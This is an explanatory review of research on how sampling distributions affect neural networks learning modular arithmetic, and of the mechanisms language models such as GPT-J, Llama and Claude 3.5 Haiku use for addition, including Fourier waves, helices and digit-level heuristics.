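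Training under a power law then goes through three stages. In the first, the error hardly depends on the stored numbers, and the stronger push moves the learner out of this flat region. In the second, the learner gets the common signs right, which raises A and so strengthens the push on every other skill. In the third, when a list contains one rare skill and three whose signs the learner already knows, the answer directly reveals the rare sign. The image-adding networks of Zhou and colleagues could learn the value of a rare character in a similar way.

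In the third stage, the learner knows something about every skill, but progress is slow because most of the remaining error comes from rare skills. The skew is a disadvantage here. In the permutation experiments, an exponent of 1.5 gave the fastest start but fell behind exponents of 1 and 1.25 by the end.

Wang and colleagues looked for the second stage in the permutation network by measuring gradients on inputs with one permutation from the rarest fifth. Once the network had begun to learn the most common fifth, these gradients were much larger when the other three permutations came from that fifth than when they came from the middle of the ranking. This is good evidence that common items help an ordinary transformer learn rare ones. But the permutations were ranked in their standard order for this test, so the common ones may also have been somewhat easier.

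### What the theory proves

Wang and colleagues prove that when frequencies are equal, a broad class of gradient-based learners needs either about d^(k/2) examples or an enormous amount of computation. When frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α above 1, they prove that about d^(2α) examples are enough. Both figures omit logarithmic factors, and the second also omits a factor that grows with k.

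The second figure has no k in its exponent, so the advantage of skew grows with the length of the list. With 100 skills and α = 1.5, the power-law figure is a million examples for lists of any length. The figure for equal frequencies is 10,000 for lists of four, a million for lists of six and a trillion for lists of twelve. The bounds prove an advantage only when k is greater than 4α, which here is 6. The permutation experiment used lists of four with the same exponent, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the argument about the first gradient may still apply.

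The positive result also assumes that the product structure is built into the learner, which has to learn only the signs. A transformer has to learn the product structure too, and the theorem doesn't show that it can. But this assumption doesn't create the gap between the two kinds of sampling, because with equal frequencies the same learner starts with a tiny gradient and takes a very long time to start making progress.

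The uniform examples contain enough information to learn the task. If we write the signs as 0 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, each example becomes a linear equation, and a program that solved these equations would need only on the order of d log d examples. Equal frequencies are a problem for gradient descent because the gradient provides almost no direction in the first steps.

For lists of two, the lower bound is only about d examples. This fits the fact that networks learn ordinary modular addition, which combines just two numbers, from uniform pairs. The theory gives no reason to expect skew to help much there.

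### Long sums with extra zeros

Modular addition becomes much harder with more numbers to add. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add between 16 and 128 numbers. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.5% of the modulus of the right answer, so random guessing would score about 1%. When they trained a network on 16 uniformly random numbers with a modulus of 257, it scored 1.2%. When they replaced some of the numbers in the training examples with zeros, the same network scored 99.8% on uniformly random test inputs.

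The number of zeros varied between examples. In the version that worked best, about a third of the entries were zeros on average. About 15% of the examples had no added zeros, and about 4% had zeros in all but one entry. An example with one remaining number only requires copying it, and an example with two is ordinary modular addition. The networks learned these short sums first and the full ones later. A curriculum that started with easy examples and then switched to the full mixture was less reliable. For 128 numbers and a modulus of 257, it averaged 85.1% over eight runs and varied widely between them, compared with a steady 95.8% for the fixed mixture.

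Adding zero doesn't change a sum, so Saxena and colleagues also tried filling the examples with a different number, such as 160. This worked about as well, and they conclude that the change in distribution matters more than which number is used. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on zero alone, but it could still come from the examples being easier. An input with many copies of 160 still has few numbers that vary, and the network only has to learn how much the copies add to the sum.

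Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, argue that this method creates a harmful mismatch between training and testing. Most of the training inputs contain zeros, but about 94% of uniform test inputs have none when there are 16 numbers and the modulus is 257. Let N be the number of terms, q the modulus, δ the average training error and ε the average error on inputs without zeros. They prove that the test error exceeds the training error by at least

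ε(1 − 1/q)^N − δ

The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that ε is large. In the 16-number case, about 14% of the training examples contain no zeros. A network with an average training error of δ therefore has an average error of at most about 7δ on such inputs, and the 99.8% score shows that the error can be very small.

Their stronger evidence comes from experiments that kept the inputs uniform and made some of the answers easier instead. For a fraction of the training examples, the network had to give the sum modulo a larger number, such as 6 × 257 = 1,542. Sixteen random numbers below 257 add up to about 2,050 on average, which wraps around 257 about eight times but around 1,542 only about once. With 100,000 training examples, the network trained this way gave exactly the right answer on 93.0% of test inputs, compared with 11.8% for the method with extra zeros. With a million examples,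 the figures were 99.4% and 63.8%.

Networks can therefore learn long sums from uniform inputs if something else makes part of the training easier. The method with extra zeros was also sensitive to details of the network. In one test with eight numbers, removing the bias terms cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%. Kikuchi and colleagues suspect that the mismatch is responsible but acknowledge having no direct evidence.

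### Is it the inputs or the answers?

Changing how often each input appears usually changes how often each answer appears. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) varied both. Their networks calculated the remainder when a^b is divided by c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. The test set had uniform inputs and balanced answers.

| | Answers left as they came | Balanced answers |
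|---|---|---|
| Uniform a and b | 13% | 28% |
| Log-uniform a and b | 80% | 79% |

In experiments by Africa and colleagues, balancing the answers directly raised accuracy only to 28%, and it didn't help at all once the inputs were log-uniform. Most of the gain from log-uniform inputs must therefore come from the inputs themselves, although Africa and colleagues attribute it to a better balance among the answers. But log-uniform sampling makes small numbers common, as it does with greatest common divisors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skew from the effect of easier examples. The best evidence for an effect of skew alone is still the work with randomly assigned ranks.

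Answer frequencies also do not explain why networks learn some modular formulas more easily than others. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on many formulas modulo 97 and recorded what share of all input pairs it needed for training. The first two columns of figures below come from counting how many of the 9,409 pairs give each answer.

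| Formula | Pairs with answer 0 | Pairs with each other answer | Smallest share that worked (from 30% up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 97 | 97 | 30% |
| 2a + b | 97 | 97 | 50% |
| ab | 193 | 96 | 30% |
| a² + b² | 193 | 96 | 30% |
| a² + ab + b² | 193 | 96 | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 193 | 96 | 90% |

The last four formulas have exactly the same answer frequencies, but the network needed 30% of the pairs for two of them and 80% or 90% for the others. The answers to (a + b)² are much less evenly distributed, since 48 of the 97 possible answers never occur, yet 30% of the pairs was enough for that formula too. Furuta and colleagues found that the structure of the formula mattered more than the answer frequencies. Powers of a + b were easy to learn, while most formulas that mixed a and b in other ways were hard.

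The training pairs were always drawn at random from the full set, so the experiments compare rules, not ways of sampling. They don't test whether a hard formula such as a³ + ab would become easier if some numbers were much more common than others.

### Does skew change the internal mechanism?

These experiments show that sampling affects whether a network learns a task and how fast. There is less evidence about whether sampling changes how the network computes its answers. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell, because networks with the same accuracy can differ internally. For example, a Fourier solution can occupy a few neurons in one network and nearly all of them in another.

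The greatest-common-divisor networks offer some indirect evidence that skewed inputs let a network apply the same procedure to more primes. The same rule predicted their outputs whether the integers were sampled uniformly or log-uniformly, and log-uniform sampling mainly added primes to the list of divisors they could detect. But Charton inferred the rule from inputs and outputs without examining the weights, and different circuits could follow the same rule.

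Africa and colleagues tested which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) mattered by replacing the outputs of individual heads with outputs from a different input. When a^b is smaller than c, so that no remainder is needed, the heads in the last layer were enough to keep the network's full accuracy. They tested only a network trained on log-uniform inputs, so there is no comparison with a network trained on uniform inputs. The permutation study measured gradients and the shape of the loss, but it didn't identify the circuit that combines the permutations.

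More direct evidence that the mix of tasks affects the mechanism comes from Furuta and colleagues, who trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together and examined its weights in terms of Fourier waves. Networks trained only on addition used a few strong frequencies, while those trained only on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, mostly through cosines. The combined network had both patterns. Addition and subtraction also shared a pattern in its output scores, although networks trained on only one of them had looked quite different. Training on 30% of the pairs was enough for each operation alone, but not for the combined network.

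The even spread in multiplication may come from only a few features. Modulo 97, every nonzero number is a power of 5, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents, so a network could multiply using a few waves over the exponents. When the sine and cosine of one such wave are broken down into ordinary waves over the numbers, together they spread evenly across all the frequencies. Furuta and colleagues don't derive the exact algorithm, so it's unclear whether their network does this.

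Training on three operations changes the rules the network has to learn, but the pairs within each operation stay equally common. Skewed sampling could affect an addition network differently. With uniform pairs and one-hot inputs, chance determines which frequencies the network uses. If some numbers were much more common than others, the frequencies would no longer be interchangeable, and the network might be more likely to use certain ones. It might also keep memorized answers for the most common pairs alongside the waves. None of the experiments on skewed sampling described here tested for either effect.

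## Does arithmetic inside language models resemble the exhaustively trained version?

Language models learn to add from natural text, along with everything else in that text. Researchers can check whether these models contain the circuit that small networks learn from exhaustive lists of sums. The operation is nearly the same in both cases, so this is a fairly direct test of whether findings from exhaustive tasks transfer.

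Neel Nanda has argued for studying small algorithmic tasks because a tiny network that does one job, with known right answers, is easier to interpret. He recommends finding the simplest setting that shows a puzzling behavior, working out what the network does there, and then checking the lessons on larger models. He guessed that some of the insights and the general approach would carry over to other problems, but that the Fourier results themselves would not, because modular addition is an odd task.

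The guess was reasonable. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so there is no obvious reason to put numbers on a circle.

### Waves in models trained on text

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the waves in GPT-2 XL too. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93," with numbers from 0 to 260. The model trained on 80% of the examples and got 99.7% of the test sums right.

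They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that left the same remainder as the right answer when divided by some number, such as every even number when the answer was 108. The first kind of layer used long waves, and the second used short waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. To test whether the model needed both, they removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of its attention layers, its feedforward layers or both.

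| Layers changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feedforward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feedforward layers mostly supply the rough size of the answer, and the attention layers contribute more to its last digit. Consistent with this, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the feedforward layers, and by less than 6 without short waves in the attention layers.

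Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the same sums from random initial weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and it showed no strong short waves. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached only 54% when trained from scratch. When they gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

The network trained only on evenly sampled sums lacked the short waves, while the network first trained on natural text had them. Uniform inputs therefore don't explain Fourier features. The modulus is a more likely cause in the small networks, and in language models something about text must produce them instead.

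### From a circle to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without training the models further. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They proposed that a model represents the number a by a fixed matrix times the list

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

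The first entry grows steadily and each pair of waves goes around a circle, so the first entry and any one pair together trace a helix. One of the nine entries, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the model's real activations for the right number raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions in which the activations varied most gave 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial in the first number gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

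At the position just before the answer, GPT-J's activations also fit a helix for the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two input helices to that position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

This is close to how small networks do modular addition, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, in which they suspect the model multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods too. The helix did worse than the nine main directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the representations of numbers have more structure than the helix captures.

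One possible reason a model would use waves for ordinary sums is that they tolerate noise. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of those sums right.

The particular periods also account for the typical mistakes. Suppose a model scored possible answers to 36 + 59 with four equally strong waves, in the way the small networks do:

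| Possible answer | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Period 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Period 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Period 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Total | 3.81 | 1.12 | 4.00 | 1.12 | 3.81 |

The right answer scores well above its neighbors but only slightly above the numbers 10 away, because 10 is a multiple of three of the four periods. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern, with 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% too high by exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on the sums they tested were also multiples of 10, although they could examine only those models' outputs.

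The randomly chosen frequencies of a small modular network correct one another better than these base-10 periods do.

### Hundreds of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, though most of the detail comes from Llama 3 8B.

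About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for that model to do each operation. Many of them followed a simple rule. One neuron was active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the scores of 158 and its neighbors. Other neurons detected an even first number or a particular remainder. The right answer gets the highest score because many such rules raise its score at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

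If the model uses these rules to produce its answers, removing one should mostly harm accuracy on the problems it applies to. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time lowered accuracy on those problems by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on problems the rule didn't cover. The model still got most of the affected problems right because other rules supported the same answers.

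They also looked for a change of method during training, like the one in grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually. At each stage they examined, the neurons that would remain at the end of training supplied on average 79% of the rules' contribution. Disabling 25 rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, they started at the earliest stage where the model was already good at arithmetic, so it could have memorized sums before then.

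### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models. They replaced its feedforward layers with a large dictionary of sparse features trained to imitate them, recorded which features influenced which, and then tested the resulting account on the original model. For 36 + 59, the model works along parallel paths:

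1. Early features pick out several properties of each number, including its last digit and its approximate size.
2. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for sums near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5.
4. Later features combine the two. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

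There is also a path of intermediate precision, and the full answer appears only in the last layers.

Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98. It kept the size of the answer but changed the last digit to 8, as if it were adding 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same logic the answer should have been 92. So the two paths are separable, but this account doesn't predict every result.

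The features that combine two last digits act as a memorized addition table. The model needs this intermediate step for a reason that applies to most networks. Before its threshold, such a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. If f(a, b) is that total, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that adds a contribution from each digit and responds when the total is positive can't detect only sums equal to 5 in one step. If it responds to both 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, it must also respond to 2 + 2 or 3 + 3, because the two pairs of sums use the same contributions. Claude 3.5 Haiku first detects specific combinations of digits and then groups them by their result. The same restriction applies to the small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which combine many neurons so that their unwanted waves cancel.

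### Waves or rules?

These accounts are more compatible than their names suggest. A feature that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule about last digits and also repeats every 10 numbers. Any pattern that repeats every 10 numbers is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, and Zhou and colleagues found most of these periods. The approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku corresponds to the long waves they found.

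Waves describe some of the rules poorly. It would take many waves to describe a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, or the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers that start with a given digit. The helix is probably a good summary of how models store numbers, while the rules better describe what individual neurons do with them.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the rules with an algorithm, which would work on every input. By that standard, the small modular network would have an algorithm and Llama 3 8B would not. The small network also adds up weak evidence, from its five frequencies, but those frequencies account for nearly everything it does. No language model's arithmetic has been described so briefly. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark needed about 4,600 neurons, or 1%, to keep 80% of the sums right, and replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly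 three-quarters of the performance.

### Adding months without a modulus of 12

Some calendar questions require modular addition. For example, finding the month four months after November, which is March, is addition modulo 12. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months in circles, and tested whether the models use those circles to answer such questions.

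| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic. In the other two models, the researchers moved the representation of a day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced everything else at that position with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the complete activations for the other day or month. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the answer matching the new day scored an average of 2.58 higher than the original answer. The difference was 2.01 when they used a circle found by a sparse autoencoder instead of one fitted to the task.

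This looks very much like the small modular networks, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) followed the computation further in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of turning around the circle.

The evidence comes from copying activations between different kinds of question. Copying the part that holds the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, tended to produce 14. Across the months questions, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting cases where it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced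 different numbers, so the model had not yet taken the remainder after dividing by 12.

The waves used in these sums have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12 or 7. Feucht and colleagues learned the directions of those waves from ordinary addition alone, then used them to change the answers to questions about months, days and hours. They had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

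The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the day or month, where the model stores which one it is. The addition happens later, at the end of the question. There, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum has formed in layer 18. Their experiment shows that models read the month from a circle, but not that they add on it. Mistral 7B might still add on the circle, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model.

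Other results also count against a general circuit for modular addition. Both studies found that these models fail when asked for a sum modulo 7 or 12 in mathematical notation. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes within a single cycle of months, days or hours were on questions that wrap around to the start. In 63% of the cases where it gave the wrong month, the transplanted result was still the correct sum. The weak point is converting a sum to a month, such as 14 to February, which the small networks never have to do as a separate step.

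### Do number frequencies explain the difference?

Some numbers appear in text far more often than others, and their frequencies have the same periods as the waves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a collection of web text. The counts have strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favor round numbers.

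Chance determines which frequencies a small network learns from uniform inputs, but the data may determine which ones a model learns from text. The same three periods appear in the number vectors of every language model that Fu and colleagues examined, regardless of architecture, and even in older word vectors built from simple word co-occurrence statistics.

A strong periodic component in the number vectors isn't necessarily usable. Suppose a model stores each two-digit number as a single value, the last digit plus B times the tens digit. If B is 0.01, then 37 becomes 7.03 and 47 becomes 7.04, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, then 28, 37 and 46 all become 10, so the last digit can't be recovered from the value. But the components with periods 10, 5 and 2 are equally strong in both cases, because they depend only on the average value for each last digit.

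Fu and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers to read remainders from the number vectors of models with about 300 million parameters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, classifiers trained on a transformer's vectors scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. Those trained on the vectors of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at chance, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's. This is a reason for caution about studies that infer a mechanism from strong waves, but less so for studies that also removed or replaced the waves and saw the answers change.

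They then altered the training text to find out what makes the waves usable. In one version, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies, which kept the skew but destroyed every link between a number and its context. The waves were as strong as before, but the classifiers fell to chance. Swapping the numbers of one passage with those of another also made the classifiers much less accurate, and allowing only two numbers in each training sequence made the last digit much harder to read. Input frequencies are therefore enough to produce waves in the vectors, but a model learns usable waves from the words and numbers that appear together.

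The opposite test would make all numbers equally common while keeping their contexts as natural as possible. Fu and colleagues didn't train this version, so it remains open whether usable waves can form without the skew.

Frequency could also affect accuracy. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues reported that language models did better on arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training data. We would expect this of a model that had partly memorized its sums, but size is a confounder, because small numbers are both more common and easier to add. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers. They attribute this in GPT-J to a general preference for smaller answers in the final scores. That preference might come from the frequency of small numbers in text, so their explanation doesn't rule out an effect of frequency. A cleaner test would compare numbers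 of similar size but different frequency, such as 200 and 197.

The mechanisms suggest why frequency might matter less for arithmetic than for facts. A particular pair of three-digit numbers may never appear in the training text, but there are only 100 pairs of last digits, and each covers about 1% of all possible sums. By splitting numbers into digits, a model turns a task with a very long tail into a small table whose entries all occur often. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku effectively performs modular addition with a modulus of 10.

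The model also uses that table when no sum is written out. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in a list of academic references, at the point where the model has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Contexts like this give the model far more practice with each pair of digits than arithmetic exercises would.

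The model may also memorize this table because it is so small. Replacing a list with a rule saves much less weight for 100 pairs than for the 12,769 pairs in the small networks' task. If so, the number of cases explains the lookup table better than their frequencies do.

### Tokenization, the missing modulus and shared circuits

The way a model splits numbers into tokens can introduce a modulus that the task doesn't have. If a model reads and writes numbers in groups of three digits, then to add 345,678 and 111,500 it has to produce 178 as the last group, which is 678 + 500 modulo 1,000. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch, sums spread over several tokens led to circular representations. When each number was a single token, the result depended on the optimizer, the method for updating the weights. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL did not develop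 short waves when trained from scratch on numbers that were all single tokens.

Most of the mechanisms described here were found in models that give each small number its own token. Gemma 2 9B gives each digit its own token, so it needs some way to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with single-digit tokens might use something closer to the method taught in schools.

Ordinary addition has no modulus, which also explains why language models need an approximate path. With a modulus of 113, the remainder is the whole answer, and no number is meaningfully larger than another. An ordinary sum has a size, which short waves can't represent. This difference would remain even if every number in the training text were equally common.

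It doesn't explain the months task, which has a modulus, yet Llama 3.1 8B still adds in base 10. The more likely reason is that the task shares a network with other tasks. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward neurons, help compute sums for months, days, hours and plain numbers. Unlike a network trained only on addition modulo 12, a model that already has an adder only needs to learn how to convert the result. Questions about months are probably too rare in text for the model to develop a separate circuit.
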